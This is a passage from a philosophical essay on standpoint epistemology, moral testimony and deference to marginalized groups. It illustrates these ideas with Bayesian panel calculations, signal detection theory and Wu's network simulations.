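Engelstad cites the psychologist John Jost, who reports that 40 to 50 percent of the members of disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show implicit bias against their own group. However, an implicit bias is an unconscious association, which a person may reject on reflection. One person's results also often change between studies, though a group's results are fairly stable. In other experiments that Engelstad cites, people who were overloaded or short of time moved toward conservative values. Pressure evidently shifts opinions, but the shift distorts moral judgment only if the conservative opinions are mistaken.

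Engelstad also describes a fault that she thinks only oppressed people develop, "epistemic hopelessness", the sense that there is no point in trying to understand one's situation. Her main example is the Crow, a Native American people whom the United States forced onto a reservation. They had organized their lives around hunting buffalo and fighting neighboring tribes, and on the reservation they could do neither. Nobody inside or outside the group fully understood the new life, and there seemed little point in working out what was wrong with the food or the housing. A person who studies her situation and concludes that it is hopeless doesn't have this fault, because she has tried to understand it. The danger is that people still won't try after circumstances have changed and they could succeed.

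Engelstad still thinks that oppressed people can gain the virtues Medina describes, most reliably in groups but sometimes on their own. She imagines a poor single mother who is exhausted and blames herself for not coping. When her child is older and she has more time, the mother starts asking why nurseries cost so much and why her employer was so unhelpful when the child was ill. If this is typical, the best judges of a hardship may be people who have been through it and have since had some relief. A panel that recruited only people still going through it would miss them.

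Poor schooling does more obvious damage, which standpoint theorists don't deny. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the philosopher Rachel Fraser said that academic writers on the subject are almost cripplingly conscious of how oppression harms people as knowers.

Dular and Ward think that critics greatly overstate the problem of internalized oppression. They point out that philosophers often draw conclusions about whole groups from the fact that some people have internalized their oppression, without showing how common this is. They also warn against inferring beliefs from behavior. A woman who gives up her job to look after the children may have no view about a woman's place, and may simply have noticed that her husband earns more. Narayan made the same point about women who wear a veil in exchange for other benefits and know exactly what they are giving up.

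These are good reasons not to infer distortion from compliance. But Dular and Ward also say it is common sense that dominant people are much more likely than oppressed people to accept oppressive norms, and they cite no survey. They add that telling oppressed people they can't trust their own minds is harmful, because people learn to trust themselves partly from how others respond to them. That is a reason to be careful about raising the worry, but it doesn't affect whether the worry is correct.

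The advantage thesis is comparative, so it can be true even if oppression distorts marginalized people's judgment a good deal. They may be wrong about their own oppression quite often and still be wrong less often than everyone else.

### What consciousness-raising adds

Standpoint theorists usually answer the distortion argument with the achievement thesis. People's experience may come mixed with shame and secondhand explanations, so they have to work on it before it amounts to a standpoint. Milanovich illustrates the difference with a case of Toole's about Elsabeth, who uses a wheelchair and attends a college in a tall building in Manhattan. She waits for elevators, and then for someone to open doors that have no automatic button. In an accessibility survey she lists what the college should fix, while her classmate Janie writes that things seem fine to her. Elsabeth needs only her social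 location to do this. If she and other disabled students began to meet, they might go further. Milanovich's account of what a standpoint can add, combined with Engelstad's account of activist groups, suggests steps like these:

1. They describe particular incidents to people who have had similar ones and need less persuading that they happened.
2. They notice what recurs. A student who thought she was always late because she was disorganized finds that everyone who relies on the elevator is late.
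3. They look for causes in the building, the timetable and the budget.
4. They reconsider their feelings. Elsabeth may decide that her shame about her body comes from her society's ideals and that she has no reason to share them.
5. They ask who else has the problem. Blind students need Braille on the elevator buttons, and trans students may also lack a safe bathroom.
6. They act on their explanation and revise it if it fails. If everyone is still late after the college installs door buttons, the doors weren't the main cause.

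The fourth step is the one that could undo an adaptive preference, because a student who no longer feels ashamed may start to want things she had given up on. It is also the hardest to check. In the sixth step the group can test its views about causes, as with the door button, but that kind of test can't show whether Elsabeth was right to stop feeling ashamed.

### The risk of being true by definition

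Milanovich mentions a case from Srinivasan that illustrates the difficulty. A woman in rural India whose partner beats her talks to people in her community and comes away believing that such violence is normal, even natural. Carmita Wood also talked to others about something painful and learned that it was common, but her group concluded that the men were doing wrong.

Almost everyone will want to say that only Wood's group raised its consciousness. But if the reason is that only Wood's group reached the right conclusion, then consciousness-raising produces knowledge by definition, as it threatened to on Toole's account. That would make the advantage thesis empty. Nothing could count against it, because any group member who disagrees has, by definition, not achieved the standpoint. Defenders of any doctrine could dismiss dissent in the same way.

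One reply is to define the achievement by how people reached their view, whatever the view is. It would help to ask Engelstad's questions about whether a group's members support one another, whether the group teaches them to defer to authority, and whether they can get hold of books or check what they read online. We could also ask whether the Indian woman could have disagreed with the people she talked to without suffering for it, and whether any of them knew of places where husbands don't beat their wives. If the answers are no, we can identify a problem with the conversation without first settling whether the violence was wrong. This makes the advantage thesis a claim about the world that could turn out to be false. Some groups will meet every condition and still reach wrong views, and Engelstad admits that a group can become overconfident.

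Milanovich replies that no one has an undistorted position from which to certify a standpoint. Each group's standards of evidence largely settle what counts as achieving one. An analysis fails if it doesn't fit the members' experience, and the group's conclusions stay open to revision. But a group with poor standards may never notice that its conclusions need revising.

Tilton and Toole's *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* accepts that marginalized people can have a false consciousness, but advises others to be slow to say so, even when a marginalized person rejects a view that progressives regard as settled. People who dismiss every dissenter lose criticism that might have corrected the progressive view. This advice seems right, and anyone who ignores it will routinely rely on the circular definition.

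### One group, many views

Critics also accuse standpoint theory of essentialism, the assumption that members of a group share a nature. Wylie says no workable version of the theory can assume this. Tilton and Toole, following Mills, distinguish two explanations of a group's advantage. One appeals to biology, such as a feminine way of thinking, and few standpoint theorists have ever used it. The other appeals to a shared position in society. Hartsock argued, for example, that women could see that their role was not natural because other people punished them for leaving it.

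The appeal to a shared position is also problematic because women don't all share one. A white lawyer and the Black woman who cleans her office may both face sexism, but in different forms. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on intersectionality, or how race, sex and class combine in a person's life, made such differences hard to ignore. Collins wrote about a standpoint of Black women, but Black women also differ in class, sexuality and disability. If every such difference defined a separate standpoint, each person would end up with their own.

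Supporters of the achievement thesis speak of a feminist standpoint instead of a women's standpoint because the people who develop it can have very different lives. Harding thought these differences were useful because each life may reveal something the others don't. But if outsiders can develop the standpoint too, it is less clear why marginalization matters. Tilton and Toole answer that a marginalized standpoint is based on what marginalized people notice and experience, whoever holds it.

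Milanovich suggests thinking of a social location as a simplified model of people who face the same conditions. Bus riders and night workers have social locations too, though neither is an identity in the usual sense. This is useful when choosing a panel. For a question about night buses, it makes more sense to look for people who ride them than for members of a group that rides them more than average.

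The law professor Randall Kennedy pressed the point about differences within groups against his own colleagues. In *Racial Critiques of Legal Academia*, which the *Harvard Law Review* published in 1989 and republished in 2020, Kennedy examined the work of three legal scholars, Matsuda among them. He broke down what he called the racial distinctiveness thesis into three claims:

- minority scholars, like all people of color in the United States, have experienced racial oppression;
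- this experience gives them a different perspective from that of their white colleagues;
- the difference shows up in valuable ways in their scholarship.

Kennedy concluded that the three scholars had not supported the thesis persuasively. He also denied that a scholar's minority status is an intellectual reason to favor her work, or that white scholars have less standing to write about race. When the article was republished, he said he stood by its key arguments.

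The first claim could be true of nearly everyone it covers even if the other two are false for many of them. Alex Johnson's reply, *Racial Critiques of Legal Academia: A Reply in Favor of Context*, provides an example. Johnson described himself as a scholar of color who did not write from a Black perspective, and warned readers not to assume that he therefore agreed with Kennedy. Kennedy's objection is strongest against treating race as a credential for an individual scholar, whose articles anyone can read and judge. It is weaker against a claim about averages, which allows for many exceptions. But a claim about averages still needs evidence that the difference exists, and members of the same group often disagree, as raters from the same group do when they label the same comments.

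### The majority or the activists

In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright gives a deliberately simple account of what a group's standpoint is when its members disagree. The group's standpoint on a question is whatever view would win a vote among all the marginalized people the question affects. Bright wants to drop the achievement thesis because it lets an elite decide in advance what the group should think, so that achieving a standpoint comes to mean agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". Like Du Bois, who mocked "car window sociology", Bright wants leaders to find out what people in the group actually say and do.

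Bright thinks others should often defer to the majority view, and supports this with the Condorcet jury theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns voters who answer a yes-or-no question, are all equally likely to be right, and make mistakes independently. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority of 11 voters is right about 75 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 voters about 98 percent. But if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time. So Bright's argument depends on how much oppression distorts judgment. A widely shared ideology could push members' accuracy below 50 percent. It could also lead them to make the same mistakes, and then asking more of them would add little.

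Milanovich objects that, under Bright's account, a leader would pass on whatever bad ideology most group members hold. On the older account, a standpoint is a critical analysis of how the members came to think as they do. Alison Jaggar said nobody could discover women's standpoint by surveying women under male dominance.

Suppose Elsabeth's college has one step-free entrance, at the back by the bins. The college sets up a panel to decide whether it is wrong to make disabled students use it, and reserves one seat for someone who can speak from their standpoint. Of the college's 100 disabled students, 70 think this is acceptable and 30 think it is demeaning. On Bright's account, a good choice would be the secretary of the disabled students' association, who has polled the members and will argue for the majority view, even though she privately finds the entrance demeaning. On the classical account,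 the college should choose someone from Elsabeth's discussion group, most of whose members think that years of being told to be grateful have taught the 70 to expect too little. It might even choose Elsabeth's support assistant, who isn't disabled but has spent a year going through the building with her.

Either choice could mislead the panel. The secretary may pass on a judgment that students reached only because they thought the alternative was no entrance at all. The activist may never mention that many students like the back door because it is next to the parking and never crowded. The college could ask the 70 for their reasons, and whether they would still find the arrangement acceptable if a ramp at the front were affordable. If most changed their minds, that would support the activists' view, but if most gave the same answer and had good reasons for it, the activists would have misread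 them. Milanovich could welcome this inquiry, since on the classical account an analysis has to fit the members' experience, but Bright's account has the advantage of requiring someone to ask them.

### Judging one standpoint from another

Wylie's answer to the bias paradox was that people can compare standpoints by ordinary standards of evidence. The philosopher Natalie Ashton doubts that standpoint theorists are entitled to say this. Cormick (2022), in *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness?*, discusses her argument, which runs roughly as follows:

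1. Whether a belief is justified depends on a socially situated perspective.
2. The belief that marginalized standpoints are better is itself a belief that needs justifying.
3. So it is justified only from some socially situated perspective.

Ashton accepts the conclusion and calls it a form of relativism. She means that nobody can rank standpoints on neutral grounds, not that all standpoints are equally good. Cormick finds this discouraging, because someone who hasn't yet adopted a standpoint would have no reason to adopt it.

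The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh had raised a similar problem for Marx. If Marx learned from the workers' point of view that it is the best one, his argument is circular. If he learned this by understanding capitalism some other way, he didn't need the workers' point of view to understand it. The Marxist writer Michael Löwy used the argument from motive to rank the workers' view above the owners'. But this assumes that owners oppress workers, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

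Much of the problem lies in the first premise, which is stronger than the situated knowledge thesis. A person's social location can affect what evidence she comes across without affecting what that evidence supports. Elsabeth knows about the doors because she has to use them, but once she shows them to Janie, Janie has the same reason to believe the building is inaccessible. The charge of relativism therefore fails against the weaker thesis. Harding's *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) quotes Donna Haraway's view that situated knowledge is compatible with a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts" of the real world.

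Cormick's own solution is to judge standpoints by their record, just as we can check a clock when we already know the time and then rely on it when we don't. Medina gives an example from Samuel Sommers's mock-jury experiments, in which half the juries were all white and half had both Black and white members. The mixed juries more often raised concerns that racism had played a part in the case. Medina argues that since we know independently that racism exists, we have reason to prefer mixed groups in future.

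However, white jurors on the mixed juries were more likely than Black jurors to raise the issue of racism. The result is therefore better evidence for mixing juries than for the judgment of Black jurors in particular. The mixed juries may also have raised racism more often without judging it more accurately. To find out, we would need cases in which we already knew whether racism had played a part.

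Moral questions need a similar check, using cases in which people from many social positions now agree about what was wrong. A group that recognized those wrongs early would have earned some trust on new questions. But its record might stop being a good guide, because later members don't necessarily live under the conditions that helped earlier members see clearly. Milanovich notes that what sociologists called "women's perspective" in the early 1970s came from a particular division of work and home life, and that the phrase now refers to different conditions.

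## What outsiders should do with moral testimony

A group with a good record can still reach a verdict whose grounds outsiders can't see. Chamberlain retells an example that the philosopher Karen Jones gave in 1999. Peter lives in a shared house, and the women there tell him that three men are sexist and racist and should not live with them. Peter sincerely opposes sexism and racism and can recognize blatant cases. He can sometimes see a subtler case once someone explains it, but he is bad at spotting the next one himself. He thinks he should be able to endorse whatever the house decides, so simply taking the women's word seems irresponsible to him, but Jones thinks he should take it.

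One reason is that the members of the house have to decide together. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that people who make joint decisions sometimes have to rely on reasons that only the others can see, and that refusing to do so can distort or even derail the discussion. If everyone had to see every reason personally, the least perceptive member would have a veto.

Peter lacks the women's skill in applying the concept of sexism. He already thinks sexism is wrong, so he doesn't need a new moral principle, and he may not even need new facts if he was in the room when the men made their remarks. The women say that the men are sexist and therefore should not live in the house. But the second part of that verdict depends on how bad it is for someone to lose a home, and the women's experience of sexism doesn't make them better judges of that.

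### Knowledge and understanding

Pure moral testimony is being told that something is right or wrong without being told why. Most people will believe a stranger about the time of the next train, but many philosophers find something odd about an adult who thinks eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so. One explanation is that the friend has no moral knowledge to pass on, because there is none. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills doubts that this solves the puzzle, partly because trusting someone can be useful even if what they pass on isn't knowledge.

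Hills's own explanation is that testimony can give people moral knowledge but not moral understanding. On her account, someone who fully understands why an act is wrong can

- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude that the act is wrong when they learn the reasons;
- draw the right conclusion about a similar act, where the reasons are slightly different;
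- give the right reasons when they learn only that the act is wrong;
- give the right reasons for the similar act too.

Peter sometimes has the first ability and mostly lacks the fourth. Hills thinks this matters because an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the right reasons, which requires understanding them. If Peter votes with the women only because they told him to, he may do the right thing without deserving much credit.

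It doesn't follow that Peter should ignore the women. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) distinguishes two easily confused claims: that people shouldn't settle for moral knowledge without understanding, and that they shouldn't accept moral testimony. The value of understanding supports only the first. Peter can believe the women now and work out later why they were right, which will probably be easier than if he had started by deciding they were wrong. Hills herself allows that knowledge without understanding is better than having neither.

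Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore a compromise on which it is never reasonable to form a moral judgment on the basis of testimony, but sometimes reasonable to revise one. On this view, testimony can show a person that she may have misjudged an act, though it can't show her that the act is wrong. The view fits Peter's case well if he has already decided that the men are harmless. It has a strange result if he was away when the men visited and has no opinion yet, because the same women, with the same skill, apparently give him no reason to believe anything.

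### Three arguments for deferring

To defer is to adopt another person's judgment because that person made it. The philosopher David Borman thinks people have to do this constantly. *First-Personal Moral Testimony* (2020) distinguishes third-personal testimony, such as "that's wrong", from first-personal testimony, such as "that's demeaning to us". Borman argues that each of us knows our own interests best, so we depend on other people to tell us how our conduct affects them. His examples include Native Americans on whether "Redskins" is an offensive name for a football team, women who wear headscarves on whether a headscarf ban would emancipate them, and old people on whether a young person's death is much worse than an old person's. Borman also argues that hearing from the people a norm affects is part of what makes the norm legitimate, so their testimony is more than information for the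 hearer to think over in private.

The last example shows a limit of the argument. An old woman knows what her remaining years are worth to her, but the question is how her death compares with a young man's, and he knows something about that too.

Borman would probably welcome the young man's testimony, because on this view everybody has an equal but different advantage. Both Jones and Borman therefore tell outsiders to listen to marginalized people, while rejecting the general claim that marginalization makes people better judges. Jones says it is enough that some people, "through social location or choice", have richer experience of certain moral problems. Peter's housemates have such experience of sexism. A nurse has similar experience with dying patients, and we can explain why we should listen to her without a theory of oppression.

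Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, defend a duty that is specific to marginalized people. A non-binary customer tells a café owner that the mermaid and the alien on the door of the all-gender bathroom are harmful, and doesn't say why. The owner is not non-binary. Pearlman and Williams think the owner ought to believe the customer if three conditions hold:

1. The owner has good reason to think that the customer knows more about the matter.
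2. The owner has no good reason to reject the claim.
3. The owner should trust the customer, who has given a personal assurance that it is true.

There is also a moral reason, because disbelieving marginalized people about their own experience fails to respect them and adds to a long history of ignoring them. Pearlman and Williams think the two kinds of reason together create a duty, although stronger considerations can override it. But respect for the customer doesn't make the claim about the mermaid more likely to be true. Someone who only wants to find out whether the sign does harm has to rely on the customer's better knowledge.

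They also distinguish believing testimony from acting on it. If a friend who once lied about a related matter confides that a teacher molested her, you may not be able to believe her fully, but you should still comfort her, and warn her if the film you have picked contains sexual violence. The owner can also take the sign down while still unconvinced. This is good advice when caution does little harm. It helps Peter less, because if he acts on the women's word and they are mistaken, three men lose their places in the house for no good reason.

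Pearlman and Williams limit their claim to cases in which the speaker has non-moral information that the hearer lacks. They therefore don't say what to do when two equally well-informed people disagree about a principle.

Chamberlain's example comes from a ten-week philosophy course in an English prison in 2022. A prisoner, whom Chamberlain calls Nick, said that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years inside, and that this was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him and still can't fully explain why it was one. The staff probably meant no harm, and eggs may be hard to cook safely for so many people. But prisoners have already lost control of most of their lives, and not being able to get even a boiled egg might humiliate them in a way that people who can boil one any morning find hard to imagine. Chamberlain concludes that people who live with many related harms are better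 placed to see what a small one adds to the rest.

This is also Chamberlain's answer to Borman, whose examples nearly all concern groups that face discrimination. If everyone had an equal advantage, that pattern would be a surprising coincidence. Another explanation is that philosophers who write about testimony choose cases in which people have ignored it, and the people who get ignored mostly have little power. Landlords also know things about renting that tenants don't, but landlords rarely have trouble getting people to listen.

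Chamberlain tests the disagreement using the example of men who complain that women are unfairly taking their jobs. Both groups have firsthand experience of the change, the men of losing out and the women of getting in. Chamberlain would trust the women, because they can see how the change fits with the other injustices they have faced. But Chamberlain also appeals to what we know about the history of employment, and someone who knew that history could reject the men's complaint without deferring to anyone.

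The egg case is harder because there is no such history to consult. Nick's remark is good evidence that the missing eggs made him feel small, and some evidence that other prisoners feel the same. Whether the lack of eggs was an injustice depends partly on why the kitchen never served them, which Nick may not have known. Chamberlain accepts that trust is only a starting point and will sometimes be misplaced. For example, if Peter's housemates accused only men who weren't white, he should suspect that a racist stereotype was influencing them and look into it before deciding.

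### What happens when deference becomes a habit

Some people defer because they think they could never understand. Kate Manne's book on misogyny concentrates on straight white women because, she explains, her privileged position would make her "inevitably" botch the rest. Tilton calls the assumption behind such remarks the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. It holds that members of dominant groups face large, inescapable limits on what they can know about other people's oppression. The thesis follows if, as some standpoint theorists have claimed, only marginalized people can achieve the relevant standpoint and nobody without it can understand certain important things.

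Tilton argues that the thesis is false and gives people an excuse for ignorance. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller, a white feminist, published an influential book on rape that repeated the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Three years earlier Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had criticized that myth and explained how it harmed Black women. So Brownmiller's race may help explain her mistake, but it didn't force her to make it. Dror, who thinks the advantage of the oppressed is contingent, also rejects this excuse. Tilton adds that people who think they can't escape their ignorance can feel comfortable with it.

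This is convincing, but people can defer without accepting the thesis. Most of us believe climate scientists because we haven't studied the climate, though we could. Tilton and Toole call this practical deference and don't object to it. Peter can defer for a similar reason, because he is currently bad at recognizing sexism and the house has to decide this week.

Tilton and Toole worry more about what happens to people who keep deferring. A café owner who takes down the mermaid sign without understanding why won't recognize the next sign with the same joke, and can't defend the decision to a customer who liked the old one. The person who complained will have to come back and do both. Tilton and Toole call such deference a form of laziness and think it defeats the purpose of standpoint theory, which is supposed to help people see through misleading ideas about their society. They want members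 of dominant groups to give marginalized people's testimony special weight and then ask why the speaker believes it.

Pearlman and Williams reply that deferring can be the start of learning. The owner can believe the customer, then go home and read what other non-binary people have written about such signs. They add the condition that the owner shouldn't look for material to undermine the testimony. That may be a decent way to treat a customer, but it is a bad rule for a researcher, who has to be willing to find out that the testimony was wrong.

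Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's objection is about who gets to testify. A journalist named Helen once offered Táíwò a story she had been planning to write, because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* explains why the offer was a trap. Táíwò is Black, but was also a tenure-track professor and the child of skilled immigrants, and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighborhood Helen had in mind. Someone who had grown up there would probably never have been on the phone with her. Táíwò points out that about 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. Anyone who defers to the Nigerians at an American university is listening to a tiny and unusual fraction of Nigerians.

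Táíwò calls the result elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. Pearlman and Williams respond that hearers have a duty to seek out different members of a group, and that nobody should treat a wealthy Black colleague's experience as typical. But they admit that their account doesn't address how people get access to the settings where they can be heard.

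Táíwò wants people to build new rooms instead, citing Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city switched its water supply to the Flint River, and within a month residents were complaining about the color and smell. State officials insisted that the water was safe. The emergency manager who had overseen the switch was Black, like many of the residents, so deferring to a Black person in the room would not have helped. Residents joined forces with scientists who had laboratories, handed out sample kits to their neighbors, and showed that the state's reassuring report on lead was fraudulent. This is a good argument for giving people the means to investigate. But the Flint dispute was about a fact, since no official argued that it was acceptable to poison children. Laboratory tests can't settle a moral question, such as whether a bathroom sign is demeaning.

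### Evidence without deference

In *Standpoint Theory's Methodological Imperatives*, Tuckwell and Yeo (2023) ask what the advantage thesis implies for people investigating oppression. One answer is that investigators can use it to decide where to look. In a later post on the Cardiff University blog, Tuckwell and Yeo consider someone who wants to know whether a remark was a microaggression. If she knows only which social group each possible informant belongs to, she will on average get a more accurate answer by asking members of the oppressed group than by asking members of the dominant group or people chosen at random.

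But she often knows more than that. If two people belong to the same racial minority and only one has suffered discrimination, she should start with that person. Social location is only a proxy for the experiences, motives and contacts that make people good informants, and direct information about these largely replaces it. Helen had used Táíwò's race as a proxy for an experience Táíwò had not had, and she could have found that out by asking.

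Tuckwell and Yeo say that this method falls short of complete deference, though they leave open whether there are moral reasons to go further. A calculation shows how much difference it makes to treat a verdict as evidence. Suppose Peter starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a certain man is sexist. A housemate who is good at spotting sexism says "he's sexist" about 80 percent of the men who are and 10 percent of the men who aren't. Once she has said it, the chance is

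(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67.

Peter himself thought the man seemed fine. But he gets that impression from 70 percent of sexist men and 90 percent of other men, so it is weak evidence that this man isn't sexist. If Peter's errors are independent of hers, his impression only lowers the chance that the man is sexist to about 61 percent.

So Peter's opinion should end up close to his housemate's, but he still makes the decision himself. He can also require more confidence for some decisions than for others. A 61 percent chance might be enough to turn down an applicant when there are plenty of others, but not to throw out someone who has nowhere else to go. But Peter has no list of men whose sexism everyone agrees on, so he can't really know that she is right about 80 percent of them.

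Brinkerhoff, in *Not So Irrelevant*, points out that a person's social identity can count as evidence both for and against her belief. A woman who realizes that she holds a belief partly because she is a woman has some reason to suspect that it is an accident of her upbringing. But if women are better placed to judge the question, the same fact is also a reason to think she is right. Both she and anyone who hears her testimony have to weigh these reasons. They will presumably favor her belief more if it is about harassment at work than if it is about the ethics of inheritance.

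### Verdicts, reasons and questions

These disagreements affect how people should collect moral judgments. Suppose a prison service wants to know whether it treats prisoners fairly. It could ask them to tick "fair" or "unfair" next to each part of prison life, such as meal sizes and kitchen cleanliness. This is cheap and may be enough for someone who plans to defer. On Tuckwell and Yeo's view, the service should also ask about relevant experience, such as how long each man has been inside, since "prisoner" is a crude category. But if half the men tick "fair" and half tick "unfair", the service can't tell which half to believe. Pearlman and Williams think that hearers who face such a split should probably suspend judgment if they have no reason to trust one side more.

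Asking for reasons helps with that. If the men who ticked "unfair" explain that the last meal comes at four in the afternoon, an official can check the timetable and notice that the same problem affects the hospital wing. This is what Tilton and Toole want, and an AI developer could similarly ask annotators to explain their labels. But explaining takes time and effort, and Pearlman and Williams warn against pressing marginalized people to keep educating everyone else.

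Chamberlain also doubts that people can always give their reasons. In experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people immediately condemned strange but harmless acts, couldn't say why, and mostly didn't change their minds. They may have had good reasons that they couldn't put into words, or no good reasons at all. A prison service that ignored every unexplained answer would lose any that rest on good reasons, and would listen mainly to prisoners who are good at writing.

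Neither form would have turned up the boiled eggs, because only someone who had gone without them would have thought to ask. Chamberlain wants philosophers to work with marginalized people over long periods and to start by trusting that the injustices these people mention are real. Tuckwell and Yeo likewise think the advantage thesis bears on which questions to investigate as well as whom to ask. If some prisoners help write the form, it may include things officials would never have noticed. But only a few can take part, and the staff may well pick good readers who cause no trouble, which is Táíwò's problem again. The prison service could reduce this problem by drawing names by lot, sending the finished questions to everyone, and including an optional space for reasons.

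## Mathematical models of what a panel loses when a group is left out

Peter could calculate how much one housemate's verdict should change his mind. A panel has to combine several verdicts, and the same kind of calculation can help it identify when a missing judge would have made a difference.

Suppose a city benefits office makes people explain their claims at an open counter, where everyone in the queue can hear. A panel must decide whether this is wrong, and starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is. Its only judge is a privileged one, an official who has never needed benefits. He correctly identifies 40 percent of wrong practices, but also calls 10 percent of the others wrong, which is his false alarm rate. The panel could add a marginalized judge, a woman who has lived on benefits for years. She correctly identifies 80 percent of wrong practices, with a false alarm rate of 20 percent.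 These numbers are illustrative.

The official says that the counter is not wrong. He says this about 60 percent of wrong practices and 90 percent of the others, so the probability that the counter is wrong falls to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.40.

If the claimant then says "wrong", and her errors are independent of his, it rises to

(0.40 × 0.8) / (0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2) = 0.73.

A panel that condemns whatever is more likely wrong than not would keep the counter without her and condemn it with her.

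In this example, the claimant's judgment of "wrong" is no more trustworthy than the official's. Both say "wrong" four times as often about wrong practices as about other ones, so the same judgment from a second official with independent errors would also have raised the probability that the practice is wrong from 0.40 to 0.73. But officials call a wrong practice wrong only half as often as the claimant does. Her approval is therefore stronger evidence than an official's. If she had agreed that the counter was acceptable, the probability would have dropped from 0.40 to 0.14.

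### Five judges and one blind spot

The panel might add four more officials instead. If all five say "not wrong" and their errors are independent, the probability falls to about 0.12. A verdict of "wrong" from the claimant would then raise it only to 0.35, and the counter would stay. But if the officials share one blind spot and so always give the same verdict, the last four add nothing. The probability stays at 0.40, and the claimant's verdict still raises it to 0.73.

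Real officials probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of all wrongs are visible only from the claimants' side of the counter, so officials condemn these 10 percent of the time, as often as they condemn harmless practices. They condemn 70 percent of the other half, so they still condemn 40 percent of wrongs overall. Five independent official verdicts of "not wrong" now lower the probability that the practice is wrong to 0.33, and a hundred more would not lower it below a third. If the claimant catches 80 percent of both kinds of wrong, her verdict of "wrong" raises it to 0.67.

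The Condorcet jury theorem, which Bright used to defend deferring to majorities, can be misleading when applied to a panel like this one. If half of all practices are wrong, each official is right 65 percent of the time, and the simple form of the theorem predicts that a majority of 101 officials will almost always be right. But each official recognizes only 40 percent of wrong practices, so the majority would condemn only about 2 percent of them, even if the officials erred independently on each one. The majority would approve nearly every practice and be right about half the time.

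A better voting rule would help a little. Five officials with independent errors would catch 66 percent of wrongs, with 8 percent false alarms, if they condemned a practice whenever at least two of them objected. If they required a majority, they would catch 32 percent. The rule also matters for the claimant. If she joins the five officials and the panel takes a simple vote, she loses five to one, and her evidence has no effect on the decision.

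### Sensitivity and threshold

Someone who says "wrong" more often may just be quicker to complain. If the claimant still condemns 80 percent of wrong practices but the share of harmless practices she condemns rises from 20 to 40 percent, her verdict of "wrong" raises the probability that a practice is wrong from 0.40 to 0.57 instead of 0.73. If she condemns 80 percent of harmless practices too, her verdict carries no information, because she condemns both kinds equally often.

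These percentages mix together a judge's sensitivity and his threshold, which are separated in signal detection theory, a theory psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals. Each practice gives the judge some impression of how bad it is, and he calls it wrong when that impression passes his threshold. Sensitivity is how well his impressions distinguish wrong practices from others. A judge can quickly lower his threshold, and he will then catch more wrong practices and raise more false alarms without getting any better at distinguishing wrong practices from others.

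If impressions follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

sensitivity = z(share of wrongs caught) − z(share of false alarms),

where z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. The official scores 1.03 and the claimant 1.68. If he lowered his threshold until he also had 20 percent false alarms, he would catch 57 percent of wrongs to her 80 percent, so she really is the better judge. But with 40 percent false alarms she scores only 1.09. An official who lowered his threshold that far would catch 78 percent, almost as many as she does. In that case the office could get nearly the same verdicts by telling him to object more readily.

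Counting complaints therefore can't show who is better at recognizing wrongs, nor can finding that one group of raters labels more comments as harmful. The panel needs to know how often a judge objects to harmless practices, which is hard to measure if the judges disagree about which practices are harmless. Suppose the officials, who share one blind spot, score the claimant against their own verdicts. She objects to 44 percent of the practices they approve, so they record a false alarm rate of 44 percent, although nearly three quarters of these objections are to real wrongs that the officials missed. They also credit her with catching only 68 percent of wrongs, because some of the practices they condemn are harmless. If they trust these figures, her objection to the counter will raise the probability that it is wrong only to 0.51.

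Leaving a judge out loses evidence if two conditions hold:

1. She says "wrong" at a different rate about practices that are wrong than about practices that aren't.
2. The other judges' verdicts don't already contain the information that hers would add.

Including her improves the panel's decisions only if her verdict can change them and the panel gives it roughly the right weight. If half of the practices are wrong, a panel that believes her false alarm rate is 20 percent when it is actually 80 percent would make 50 errors in every 100 decisions, while the official alone would make 35.

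### Learning from people who don't listen

The example assumed that the claimant had an advantage. Wu's dissertation, *Those Who Know Better* (2023), which includes the 2022 paper on networks, shows how a group could gain an advantage even if its members start out no better than anyone else. Simulated agents have to find out which of two options works better. They know that option A succeeds half the time, but not whether option B succeeds slightly more or slightly less often. B is in fact better. In one of Wu's illustrations, a consultant named Hana tests whether merit or structural bias better explains a company's decision to hire someone from a particular social group.

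The agents begin with random opinions. In each round they do the following:

1. Those who think B is probably better try B, and the rest use A.
2. They report their results to their neighbors in the network.
3. Marginalized agents update their beliefs on every report they receive, while dominant agents ignore reports from marginalized agents.

Agents update by Bayes' rule, as in the panel example. If B's success rate must be either 60 or 40 percent, one success with B raises an agent's confidence that B is better from 0.70 to 0.78. No one learns anything from the use of A, because everyone already knows its success rate.

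A community can therefore get stuck. If B has an unlucky start and everyone hears about it, everyone may switch to A, and no new results arrive to correct the mistake. In Wu's model, dominant agents hear less, so they take longer to give up on B. Marginalized agents hear about these extra trials and can change their minds again. Wu ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with between 3 and 18 agents. The marginalized group found the truth more often and faster than the dominant group. It also found the truth more often than a community in which everyone listened to everyone, except where the problem was so easy that learning took only a few rounds. The community as a whole did worse than one in which everyone listened to everyone, and in some runs it split permanently, with the marginalized agents right and the dominant agents wrong.

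The dominant group performed exactly as it would have if the marginalized agents had not existed. In a community of 18 with six marginalized members, the dominant agents had evidence from only 12. But they would have lost just as much by ignoring any other six, because all agents in the model are equally good observers. The result is therefore a good argument against ignoring any group of people, whether or not they are marginalized.

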